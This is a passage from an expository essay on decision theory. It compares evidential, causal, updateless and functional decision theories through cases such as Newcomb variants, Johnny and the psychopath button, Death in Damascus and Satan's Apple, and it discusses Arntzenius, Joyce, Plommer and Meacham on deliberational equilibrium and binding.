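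A CDT agent whose situations are "the Yankees win" and "the Yankees lose" backs the Yankees throughout and makes 70 cents a game. In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that this agent has no credences about which bet he will take. The assumption matters because, if he were sure of backing the Yankees and heard "you will lose", he would infer that the Red Sox were going to win, and switching to them would look $4 better.

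Arntzenius's other answer to the taunt is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where followers of both standard rules end up poorer than people who "insanely" take only A even though they can see what is in both boxes. Arntzenius thinks that this outcome, which everyone can foresee, is hardly an argument that the insane are more rational. He gives no further reason for calling them insane. He is answering someone who defends EDT by pointing to the winnings of one-boxers, and that person also takes both boxes here. An updateless agent takes only A, so she can count the example as another case in which following her theory makes her richer.

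Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend EDT against the betting case with two objections, one of which is that the example is subtly incoherent. They rely on Michael Dummett, who held, roughly, that someone cannot coherently believe she can affect a past event if she can also find out before she acts, whatever she intends to do, whether that event happened. This problem can easily arise in the betting case. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and a bettor plans to back the Red Sox if the predictor says she will win her bet and the Yankees if it says she will lose. Whatever the predictor says will be false. Meacham, who uses the case to argue about agents who can bind themselves in advance, excludes bettors with plans like hers.

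Another repair is to let the predictor make mistakes. Suppose his announcements are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever team wins and however Mary bets. Every combination of announcement, bet and result is then possible. Mary still prefers the Red Sox by about 75 cents after either announcement, and she still loses money in the long run. So the case against EDT does not seem to depend on a perfect predictor.

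Ahmed and Price's other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) makes a similar reply, which Schwarz has examined in detail. Ahmed says that whether an act foreseeably does worse should be judged on the agent's own evidence. Mary has heard the announcement. Among bettors who have heard "you will win", those who back the Red Sox make $1 more than those who back the Yankees, and the same holds among those who have heard "you will lose". Yankees backers make more overall only because they hear good news nine times as often. Likewise, someone who sees an empty transparent box can't foresee getting a million, whatever she does. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the opaque box contains, so Ahmed can still count one-boxers' winnings in favour of EDT.

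Schwarz replies that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because judging acts by their expected payoff, conditional on the act and the evidence at the time of choice, is just judging them by EDT. He would rather compare people who face the same facts outside their control (the same box contents or the same winning team), and by that standard CDT does better in both games. He admits that he has no neutral argument for his way of grouping people either, and he thinks arguments from wealth always beg the question. Defenders of FDT group people differently again, counting the person who sees a million and the person who sees an empty box as facing the same problem.

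Other critics of EDT also have doubts about the betting case. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, find it odd that anyone would predict whether bets will win and that the argument applies only to long-run tendencies. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, offers a game without such announcements. A player sees how a fair coin lands and says "up" or "down". A demon has reliably predicted her plan but can't see the coin. It hears what she says and guesses how the coin landed.

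| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says "down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads she should say "up". If she also plans to say "up" on tails, the demon learns nothing from her word and guesses at random, so she averages 34 on tails. If she plans to say "down" on tails, he guesses correctly and she gets 44. EDT therefore recommends saying "down" on tails. But the demon can then infer heads when she says "up", so she gets 40 on heads and averages 42 overall. If she always said "up", she would average 127. One version of CDT, due to J. Dmitri Gallow, recommends always saying "up".

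Weatherson does not think this makes Gallow's theory better. If the prize of 400 were only 50, always saying "up" would average 39.5 and EDT would be ahead, although both theories would recommend the same choices as before. Weatherson concludes that comparing wealth is about which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, and that EDT and CDT agents don't decide by asking this. UDT agents do ask it, because they compare whole plans before seeing the coin, so an updateless player would always say "up" when the prize is 400 and would switch to "down" on tails when it is 50.

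### Paying not to know

If Mary could look into box A before choosing, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. Her expected winnings, as EDT calculates them, would fall from $9 to $2, so she should pay up to $7 to be kept from looking. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version with larger stakes, called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An agent who knows that she follows EDT pays, because she will take one box only if she stays ignorant. She should be willing to pay far more than $1, up to the amount she would pay to bind herself to taking one box.

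Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this is EDT's worst result, since the agent is at least protecting herself from a later choice she now thinks is bad. They add a case where the payment offers no such protection. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. A light in his cell flashes twice, and the captors erase his memory between the flashes. Each flash is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later flash is also red. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

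If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red flash leaves him 90 per cent confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, the flash is weaker evidence, because it may be one that he rigged. His credence in torture is then about 86.7 per cent in a version where the two flashes differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are exactly alike. Since paying is evidence that he is less likely to be tortured, EDT recommends it if he cares enough about avoiding torture. But the captors torture payers as often as non-payers.

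Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", and Isaacs and Levinstein think that John's case proves Lewis right in a way that Newcomb's problem does not. The case also fits Arntzenius's diagnosis. If John learned how the coin had landed, he would see that paying only costs him a dollar, whether it was heads or tails. His preference for paying therefore violates Weak Desire Reflection.

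An updateless agent pays in neither case. In Optional Newcomb, she loses nothing by looking, because her policy is to take one box whatever she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares claim more generally that FDT agents never assign a negative value to information. In John's case, the updateless agent evaluates paying using the credences she held before any light flashed. On those credences, the chance of torture is one half whether or not she pays, so even updateless EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

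### Two ways to remove the reversal

Before she looks, Mary values taking only box A at $9 and taking both boxes at $2, but she will prefer taking both afterwards. Arntzenius removes this mismatch by changing the earlier valuation. If Mary follows CDT, she values the acts at $5 and $6 from the start, conditions on whatever she sees, and takes both boxes. Under UDT, Mary instead keeps her original valuation after seeing the contents and takes only box A. Under either theory, she can predict her later preference and already shares it. If she gets to look before choosing, she averages $2 under CDT and $9 under UDT.

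Taken literally, Weak Desire Reflection permits both solutions. An updateless agent's desirabilities satisfy the equation trivially, since the values that guide her choice don't change when she learns something. The argument from the friend's advice, however, favours CDT. A friend who has looked into the boxes and updated will always say "take both", and the updateless agent will ignore him.

She has a reason for doing so. The predictor responds to what she will do, so if she is disposed to take this friend's advice, he will predict that she takes both boxes and leave A empty. That disposition costs her $7 on average, even before the friend speaks. Arntzenius's argument relies on the premise that the circumstances the friend reports would have been the same whether or not she was disposed to follow his advice. This is true of almost any ordinary advice, which is probably why the premise sounds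 so obvious. A causal decision theorist can answer that the boxes' contents are already fixed when the friend speaks, and that the friend wants her to have as much of them as possible.

### Reversals about commitments

Acts and commitments can both produce foreseeable conflicts, but Weak Desire Reflection doesn't catch those that involve commitments. Suppose Mary follows CDT and hears about the game before the predictor has examined her. She would bind herself to take only box A, since this would cause him to expect it and raise her expected payoff from 2 to 9. Once he has made the prediction, she wants to take both boxes and would pay to escape any commitment she had made. Yet none of her valuations has moved in an expected direction. She has always thought that the act of taking only A, considered apart from its connection with the commitment, was worth $1 less than taking both. She valued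 binding herself, which is a different, earlier act.

Counterfactual Mugging shows this more starkly. Suppose that before the coin toss and Omega's prediction, the agent can sign a contract that forces her to pay if the coin lands tails. This table lists the values according to CDT, relative to not signing or not paying, and assumes that Omega predicts perfectly.

| | Before the toss | After tails | After heads | Average after the toss |
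|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having signed the contract | +$4,950 | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| The act of paying when asked | −$50 | −$100 | $0 | −$50 |

In each row, the value before the toss equals the average value after it, so the agent satisfies Weak Desire Reflection. If the coin lands tails, she wishes she hadn't signed, but only in the way anyone regrets a good bet that lost. The conflict is between the rows, because even before the toss she would pay thousands of dollars to force herself to perform an act to which she assigns negative value.

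EDT also meets the requirement here, although it fails with Mary's boxes. Under EDT, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 before the toss. It is worth −$100 if the coin lands tails and $10,000 if it lands heads, which also averages $4,950. The two formulas for conditional credence agree here because a fair coin is independent of what the agent is disposed to do. Yet LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes both CDT and EDT as dynamically inconsistent about the mugging, since their followers would see the value of agreeing beforehand and then refuse. The case that most clearly separates UDT from its rivals therefore does not violate Arntzenius's requirement.

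A stronger requirement might say that an agent should never want to force her later self into an act that the later self, having only learned more, will want to avoid. But someone who makes an ordinary bet on a coin toss wants to be bound to pay if she loses, since otherwise nobody would bet with her. After losing, she would rather keep her money. The stronger requirement would count this reluctance as irrational even if nobody could enforce the debt and she cared only about money. An updateless agent accepts this verdict, provided the other bettor could tell in advance whether she would pay. Arntzenius has no reason to accept it, because he thinks a rational agent takes the extra dollar when she can see it in front of her.

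## Arntzenius's rule that deliberation should end in equilibrium

CDT passes the test that EDT fails, but Arntzenius thinks it has a different fault. Some CDT agents can foresee that they will regret a choice as soon as they have made it, before they get any outside information. In the second half of his paper, he describes such a case and modifies CDT to deal with it.

### Johnny and the button

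The case is one of several counterexamples to CDT that Andy Egan published in 2007. Johnny can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like them dead, but would rather let them live than die himself. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. Not pressing is worth 0 either way. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it is 0.9 conditional on his pressing and 0 conditional on his not pressing.

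According to CDT, pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so Johnny decides to press. Once he is sure he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and pressing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. (The paper has −80, which looks like a slip.) Now he would rather not press. But if he settles on not pressing, he becomes sure he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks better by 10.

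Decision theorists call this *decision instability*. It doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who is sure she will take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty but still prefers taking both.

Egan thinks that Johnny plainly shouldn't press and that CDT is therefore wrong. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about the case and can imagine a causal decision theorist telling Johnny to ignore what pressing would reveal about him. But Arntzenius is bothered that Johnny will regret whatever he decides.

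### Deliberating in small steps

Arntzenius's remedy is that Johnny should not jump from "pressing looks better" to being certain that he will press. Under *deliberational decision theory*, in its causal version, he moves gradually:

1. He calculates the causal expected utility of each act from his present credences.
2. He compares each act with the status quo, which is the average of those utilities, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to perform each act.
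3. He becomes somewhat more confident that he will perform the acts that beat the status quo.
4. He adjusts his credences about the world to match, normally by leaving his credences conditional on each act as they were.
5. He recalculates, and stops when the rule no longer tells him to change anything.

If *q* is Johnny's credence that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9*q*. Pressing is then worth −100 × 0.9*q* + 10 × (1 − 0.9*q*), which simplifies to 10 − 99*q*.

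| Credence in pressing | Credence in being a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/90 (about 0.011) | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 5.05 |
| 10/99 (about 0.101) | 1/11 (about 0.091) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | −9.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −89 |

Johnny starts in the top row and leans further towards pressing for as long as it is worth more than 0. If he overshoots, pressing is worth less than 0 and he leans back. He stops when 10 − 99*q* = 0, so his credence in pressing is 10/99 and his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 × 10/99 = 1/11.

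Arntzenius gives credences of 10/110 for pressing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. With those credences, pressing would still have an expected utility of 1, so Johnny would keep deliberating. Since 10/110 equals 1/11, Arntzenius seems to have assigned the correct credence for being a psychopath to pressing instead, but his argument doesn't depend on the figures.

### Why a stopping point exists

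Arntzenius assumes that the updating rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the credences Johnny starts with never causes a jump in his updated credences. With two acts, the rule takes each value of *q* from 0 to 1 to a value in the same range. It can't lower *q* from 0 or raise it from 1, so the adjustment is upward or zero at 0 and downward or zero at 1. Because the adjustment can't jump as *q* varies, it must be zero for some value of *q*.

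Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to any finite number of acts and situations. By the theorem, any continuous map from a convex, compact, finite-dimensional space to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A space is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and compact if it is closed and bounded. The possible distributions of credence over acts and situations form a space that meets these conditions, so at least one of them is an equilibrium.

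A predictor could upset this by paying only agents whose final credences are neither 0 nor 1. Arntzenius replies that the laws of physics are probably continuous, in which case no physical system could respond so abruptly. But an agent might wrongly believe that she was facing such a predictor.

The theorem also doesn't show that deliberation reaches the equilibrium. If Johnny adjusts too much at each step, he may keep jumping back and forth across 10/99. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, adds that a stable equilibrium is not always guaranteed with more than two acts. Arntzenius avoids the problem by treating the gradual process as a "crutch". He says an ideally rational person never has the wrong credences, so she is always in equilibrium.

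There can also be several equilibria. Suppose an infallible predictor put $100 in box A if he expected the agent to take A, or $10 in box B if he expected her to take B, and she may take only one box. If her credence in taking A is *q*, then A is worth 100*q* and B is worth 10 × (1 − *q*). She is in equilibrium if she is sure of A, if she is sure of B, or if *q* is 1/11, where each box is worth about $9.09. If *q* started below 1/11, deliberation would lead her to take B.

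Arntzenius thinks it would be unfortunate for an ideally rational person to end up in the worse state, so he adds that she must be in an equilibrium with the highest utility, which in this example means being sure of taking A. He gives no causal reason for this requirement, and being sure of A doesn't put $100 in the box. Comparing states by their utility is more like an updateless agent's comparison of policies, except that Arntzenius compares only states that are already equilibria by CDT's standard.

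### Credences instead of coins

In game theory, a mixed decision is a choice that gives each of several acts some probability. For Arntzenius, making a mixed decision is just having certain credences about one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. Game theorists often picture a player who tosses a coin or spins a wheel, but he rejects this picture because people rarely have a random device that can act for them. An agent who had one would face a different problem, with infinitely many acts to choose from, one for each setting of the device.

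So his theory doesn't evaluate acts. It requires Johnny to be about 10 per cent confident that he will press, but doesn't settle whether he should. Arntzenius calls this "odd, to say the least" and admits that he isn't entirely happy about relying on mixed decisions. He accepts them because they remove the instability and connect decision theory with game theory.

Arntzenius takes the connection between deliberational and Nash equilibria from Brian Skyrms's 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed decisions, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only her own. Suppose each player treats the others as part of the world and deliberates as Johnny does. Suppose they also start with the same credences about everyone's acts, see no correlation between different players' acts, know one another's updating rules, and use those rules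 to predict one another. Then the deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria.

These are strong assumptions, as Arntzenius says. The assumption that there are no correlations also excludes games between copies of the same agent, like the one that led Dai to revise UDT. Without correlations, evidential and causal deliberation give the same result, so the link to game theory doesn't favor the causal version.

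### Whether CDT needs the extra rule

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, agrees with Arntzenius that deliberation should end in equilibrium but thinks CDT already requires this. He argues that an agent should act on her expected utilities only once her beliefs include all the free and relevant evidence about what her acts would cause. He compares an agent who acts on her first calculation to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at one she already holds. When Johnny notices that pressing looks best, he learns that he is more likely to press than he thought, and so more likely to be a psychopath. He has to take this into account before he acts, and he will keep getting more such evidence until he reaches equilibrium.

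Joyce also rejects the maxim that a rational person can't foresee regretting her decisions. In equilibrium, Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11. The expected loss from pressing is 100 × 1/11, or about 9.1, and the expected gain he misses by not pressing is 10 × 10/11, also about 9.1. He knows he will regret either choice, but he doesn't know which regret would be justified by the facts. Joyce concludes that his expected utilities already give the possible regrets their proper weight, so Johnny may press or not.

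The numbers support Joyce's claim that Johnny satisfies Weak Desire Reflection, the requirement that expected information should not reverse a preference. Johnny thinks there is a 10/99 chance that he will decide to press, after which pressing will be worth −89 to him, and an 89/99 chance that he will decide against it, after which pressing will be worth 10. The average is 0, which is what pressing is worth to him now. The same holds for every value of *q*. Arntzenius's complaint about Johnny therefore requires the stronger maxim, and his argument from the friend's advice doesn't support that maxim, because the advice would depend on which act Johnny had chosen.

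Many people will still think Joyce is wrong to permit pressing. He permits it even when pressing is almost perfect evidence of disaster, and says that strong intuitions about such cases may reflect ordinary mistakes in judging risk.

Armendt thinks both philosophers ask too much. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it can be rational to stop early and do whatever looks best at that moment. Armendt argues that CDT has an answer at every stage, and that Egan wrongly holds it to its first answer after Johnny's beliefs have changed. Someone who can see that the options will end up tied may pick either one. This is practical advice, since few people could calculate their equilibrium credences in a complicated case, but it also allows a hurried Johnny to press the button because of its initial expected utility of 8.9.

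Arntzenius also leaves open how an agent should adjust her other credences as she leans towards an act. Joyce worked through the alternatives in the slides for a talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009). He used another of Egan's cases, in which a brain lesion makes people both readier to shoot a tyrant and certain to miss. If the agent holds fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, she ends up 60 per cent confident that she will shoot. If she holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, she ends up 40 per cent confident. She is indifferent between the acts either way, so Joyce's verdict on them is the same. The difference matters more for Arntzenius, because his theory evaluates only the agent's credence in shooting.

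### What a mixed decision is worth

Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius's remedy doesn't remove regret. A game-show host has put $100 in whichever of two closed boxes he foresaw the contestant would not take. She gets an extra $10 if she takes box A. In equilibrium, she has credence 11/20 that she will take A, and each box is worth $55 to her. Deliberational decision theory averages these figures, so it values the mixed decision at $55 too.

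The average would be correct if the host could foresee only her probabilities. But if he foresees which box she will take, she never gets the $100. She gets $10 if she takes A and nothing if she takes B, so the mixed decision is worth 11/20 × $10 = $5.50. As soon as she has made it, she would prefer the certainty of taking either box to the mixed decision.

The same calculation applies to Johnny. In equilibrium, his credence that he will press and is a psychopath is 1/11, and his credence that he will press and isn't one is 1/99. A mixed decision with those probabilities is worth −100 × 1/11 + 10 × 1/99, or about −9, whereas he values both pressing and not pressing at 0. Plommer proves that the same is true of every mixed decision in unstable problems with two acts and two states, as long as each act is equally strong evidence about the world whether or not it results from a mixed decision.

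One might reply that the outcome of a mental coin toss could hardly reveal whether Johnny is a psychopath. Plommer answers that pressing would then no longer be the evidence of psychopathy that the story says it is. Arntzenius has a better reply. On his official view, a mixed decision is a state of credence, so Johnny has nothing further to do or regret. Plommer accepts this and concludes that the rule is right about credences, but for Joyce's reason and not because it prevents regret.

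Johnny will eventually press or not press, and if he sees his finger moving towards the button, his credence that he will press rises above 10/99 and he wants to stop. The drawback of the reply is that Arntzenius's theory provides no guidance at that point. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, find this unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action.

### Equilibrium and updateless choice

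An updateless agent ranks policies using a prior that stays fixed while she deliberates. Arntzenius's agent instead looks for credences about her present acts that are stable given everything she has learned so far, and she treats her own leanings as further evidence.

Deliberating this way leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In Mary's version, taking both is worth $1 more than taking only A, whatever she believes about the contents, so it beats the status quo until she is certain of taking both. That certainty is the only equilibrium, so requiring her to be in the best equilibrium makes no difference. She then expects $2. In Counterfactual Mugging she refuses to pay, like any other CDT agent.

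The theories also disagree about an unstable case that Gibbard and Harper introduced. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death's predictions are perfect, survival is worth $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. If *q* is the man's credence that he will flee, staying is worth 1,000*q* and fleeing is worth 1,000 × (1 − *q*) − 1. Both are worth $499.50 when *q* is 0.4995. An FDT or UDT agent stays, because she reasons that Death will be wherever she goes, which makes staying worth $0 and fleeing worth −$1.

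Levinstein and Soares object that an equilibrium agent sometimes pays to flee although she is sure to die either way. They also use Arif Ahmed's case, in which travel is free and the agent can pay $1 to let a coin that Death can't predict choose her city, which would give her a half chance of surviving. By CDT's calculation, the toss is worth $499 and at least one city is always worth $500 or more, so she turns the toss down and dies. *Dicing with death*, a blog post that responds to Ahmed, holds that in the only equilibrium she is exactly undecided between the two cities and certain that she won't toss the coin. Something other than deliberation must then break the tie, and if Death can predict the result, being undecided doesn't protect her.

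FDT has no such trouble with Death, but its advice to Johnny depends on what psychopathy is. If being a psychopath means being disposed to do such things, then his decision procedure partly determines whether he is one, and he shouldn't press. Psychopathy might instead be a condition that bypasses his reasoning and sometimes controls his actions directly. Levinstein and Soares analyse the shooting case this way and conclude that the agent should shoot, because the connection between the lesion and shooting doesn't run through her decision procedure.

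### Does one more step turn the rule into FDT?

*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, a forum post, argues that Joyce's version of CDT is an incomplete form of FDT. In its version of the Damascus problem, the agent outputs a number X between 0 and 1 instead of choosing a city. A random process then draws another number between 0 and 1, and she flees if the draw is below X. Death can foresee both numbers. If she outputs 0.3, she flees 30 per cent of the time, Death is always in the city where she ends up, and she loses 30 cents on average. In general, an output of X is worth −X dollars, so she should output 0 and stay, as FDT recommends. The post concludes that equilibrium CDT should have given this answer all along, because the extra step makes no causal difference.

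The calculation assumes that Death's prediction varies with whatever output the agent is considering, which is not how a causal decision theorist evaluates acts. If the agent is sure that she will output 0, she is sure that Death will be in Damascus, so outputting 1 is worth $999 to her. Being certain of outputting 0 is therefore not an equilibrium. She is in equilibrium if she has credence 0.5005 that she will output 0 and 0.4995 that she will output 1, because every output is then worth $499.50. The extra step doesn't change CDT's original answer.

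The post already addresses part of this reply. According to the post, those credences suit only a weaker opponent, "Average Death", who knows the agent's probabilities but not what she will output. An agent who treats the two opponents alike ignores relevant information, which Joyce forbids. The post adds that the equilibrium approach is already no longer strictly causal.

But Joyce's agent uses what she knows about herself to form one view of where Death is, and then judges every act by that view. The post has her use a different view for each output, which is what Joyce criticises in EDT. This change, not the random device, produces the new answer. EDT gives the same answer, so it doesn't show that the agent has come to follow FDT in particular.

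The argument is even weaker against Arntzenius, who never accepted Joyce's principle about information and treats a choice among settings of a random device as a different problem. But it does show, as Plommer also noticed, that the agent values each of her options at $499.50 while knowing that she will die whichever she takes. That is a reason to doubt equilibrium CDT, and someone persuaded by it might adopt the post's way of evaluating acts. That person would still update on what she observes, and so would still refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging.

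## Meacham's argument that inability to commit is no excuse

Many of the agents described so far would have done better if they could have *bound* themselves, that is, committed irrevocably in advance to a course of action. In reply to a paper by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Meacham argues that a decision rule is no less at fault for a disaster just because binding would have prevented it. This conclusion led him to propose his own rule.

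### Satan's Apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003, published in *Mind* in 2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may take any number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden.

In Meacham's numerical version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is a quarter and is worth 1/4, and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Leaving the Garden is worth -10 to her. Satan takes one minute to make the first offer and half as long for each one after that, so he finishes them all in two minutes.

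| What Eve takes | Value of the apple | Cost of leaving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first piece only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first ten pieces | about 0.999 | 0 | about 0.999 |
| Every piece except the first | 0.5 | −10 | −9.5 |
| Every piece | 1 | −10 | −9 |

The first piece adds 0.5 whether Eve takes none of the others or all of them. Taking it can't affect whether she has to leave, because one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every later piece. If she thinks that her decision about one piece neither influences her other decisions nor is evidence about them, both CDT and EDT require her to take each piece when it is offered. She ends up at −9, although she could foresee this and could have had 0 by declining everything.

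If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, neither rule leads her to disaster. Each piece is worth taking whatever else she takes, but Arntzenius and colleagues argue that this would mean her selection must include every piece only if she had finitely many options. For example, if your green trousers go better than any others with every combination of your other clothes, your best outfit includes them. But Eve has no best selection, because she can improve any finite one by adding a piece. In such cases, Meacham permits any option whose expected utility is within a tiny margin of the upper limit, so she may take some very large finite number of pieces.

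When Satan offers the pieces one at a time, what Eve should do depends largely on whether her present choice influences her later ones. If taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million and no more. But if she can neither influence her later choices nor bind herself, resolving to stop after a million doesn't help, because piece 1,000,001 will still be worth taking when Satan offers it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that in this case rationality requires her to take every piece.

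To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 wants what is best for Eve and knows he can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every adviser reasons well, but Eve still has to leave. An adviser who followed EDT and thought the others resembled him could treat his own refusal as evidence that they would refuse too. The three philosophers favour CDT, so they reject that reasoning.

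They also deny that Eve's choices are irrational as a sequence even though each is rational. They argue that people face one decision at a time, so a norm that applied only to whole sequences could not motivate anyone. They conclude that agents like Eve are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

### The Binding Principle

Meacham turns this defence into a general claim, which he calls the *Binding Principle*. If a decision rule has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the rule. Arntzenius and colleagues never state the principle in these terms. In a draft from May 2009, Meacham reported that one of them had confirmed that this was his view. In the published paper, he wrote that "the authors" had confirmed it.

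Elga pointed out that the principle needs an exception. Suppose a rule requires agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. It gives terrible advice only to agents who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it for that reason. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts available to her.

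"Binding" could mean having extra options, such as signing a contract that settles what the agent will do later, or having extra willpower, so that she always carries out her plans. Meacham argues that the defence of Eve needs extra options, because willpower would not help an agent who follows standard decision theory at every step. If her plan agrees with the theory, she ends up where she would have ended up anyway, and she can't carry out any other plan while still following the theory.

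Meacham defines the first sense using decision trees, which branch wherever the agent has a choice. At each of these points, he adds one *binding act* for every comprehensive strategy, a function that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A binding act takes the agent straight to the outcome she would reach by following that strategy from there on. He also allows partial binding acts, which settle some later choices and leave the rest open.

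Eve's kind of binding has to be perfectly reliable, and no real contract is. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that a tiny chance of failure would ruin it. If Eve commits herself to stopping but still has an independent chance of one in ten million of accepting each later piece, then with probability 1 she will accept infinitely many.

### Who can still ask "why ain'cha rich?"

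The Binding Principle protects both CDT and EDT from Satan's Apple, but it also affects the dispute between them. CDT's defenders answer the taunt that CDT leaves its followers poorer by citing two cases where EDT makes its followers poor too: the game with transparent boxes and Arntzenius's bets with announcements, which Meacham presents in a version with ten games. Meacham shows that neither answer works if agents follow the principle.

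| Agent and game | Typical result if she can't bind herself | Typical result if she can |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, transparent boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| EDT, ten bets with announcements | −$7 | +$7 |
| CDT, Newcomb's problem with a prediction made before her birth | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent who can bind herself commits to taking one box before she sees the contents, and to backing the Yankees before she hears any announcement. She therefore loses only when she can't bind herself, and the principle excuses those losses.

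A CDT agent would also bind herself to taking one box if the prediction had not yet been made. Meacham therefore considers a predictor who examined the situation before the agent was born. Nothing she does now can cause a different prediction, so by CDT's standard she gains nothing from committing to one box. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000 whether or not she can bind herself. The Binding Principle does not excuse this result, so under the principle the taunt counts against CDT alone.

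A critic might try to build a matching case against EDT with an agent whose very first credences already include what is in the boxes, so that she would take both boxes even if she could bind herself. Meacham replies that the taunt doesn't apply to her, because she never expected one-boxing to make her richer. The taunt works against agents who expect in advance that an act will make them richer and then do something else.

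A critic could appeal instead to objective chances, since the predictor might have had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. Meacham answers that if the agent doesn't know the chances, the case only exploits her ignorance. If she does know them, her credences are out of line with them, so it is no surprise that she does badly.

### Rules that recommend themselves

The second debate that Meacham considers began with Brian Skyrms, who observed in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem, so one can use a rule to decide which rule to adopt. In Meacham's version, a rule is *self-recommending*, given certain credences and utilities, if the strategies its followers actually carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

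Some failures of this test are harmless. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads but expects to forget this before she can bet. She would rate "always bet on heads" above the strategy she will follow, because she expects her later credences to be worse. The same can happen if she expects her values to change. It can also happen to an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but expects to give in if he goes. Meacham excludes these cases by considering only agents who expect to update by conditioning, keep the same utilities and follow the rule without lapses.

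Both standard rules, EDT and CDT, still fail. In the transparent game, EDT ranks "take one box whatever you see" above what its followers do. In Satan's Apple, CDT ranks "take the first 100 pieces and stop" above taking them all. CDT also fails in finite cases. Mary, the agent in Arntzenius's small Newcomb game, would commit to one box if she heard about the game early enough. Meacham argues that both rules pass if agents can bind themselves, because their followers then commit to the strategies the rules rank highest. The Binding Principle would therefore excuse this fault too.

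How well a rule does on this test depends on which problems the agent expects to meet. A case from Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* illustrates this. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take both boxes in the *ordinary* Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the revenge game, so people disposed to one-box in the ordinary game get $1,000 and those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to face either game, and the predictors are perfect, she can expect an average of $500,500 as a one-boxer and $501,000 as a two-boxer.

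A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the two games aren't equally likely, because people constantly decide whether to trust one another by guessing how the other person would behave, but few reward the untrustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so everyday cases may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. If the commenter is right about the frequencies, a disposition to one-box could still be better.

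### Dithering in Damascus

Meacham's third debate is about decision instability. He doesn't find the original Death in Damascus case very troubling for CDT, because the man will still go to either Damascus or Aleppo. He thinks a longer version, which Reed Richter suggested in 1986, is worse for CDT.

In Richter's version, the man starts halfway between the cities and chooses his direction one step at a time. Each city is an hour away, and night falls in five hours. If he is still in the desert at nightfall, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. He is also tired and thirsty, so he wants to arrive soon.

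Suppose he heads for Aleppo. As he gets closer, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and so more confident that Death is waiting there. If surviving is worth 1,000 to him and his credence that Death is in Aleppo rises to 0.51, going to Damascus is worth 510 and going to Aleppo 490. A difference of 20 could easily outweigh the discomfort of walking back a few steps, so he turns round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wanders for about four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city.

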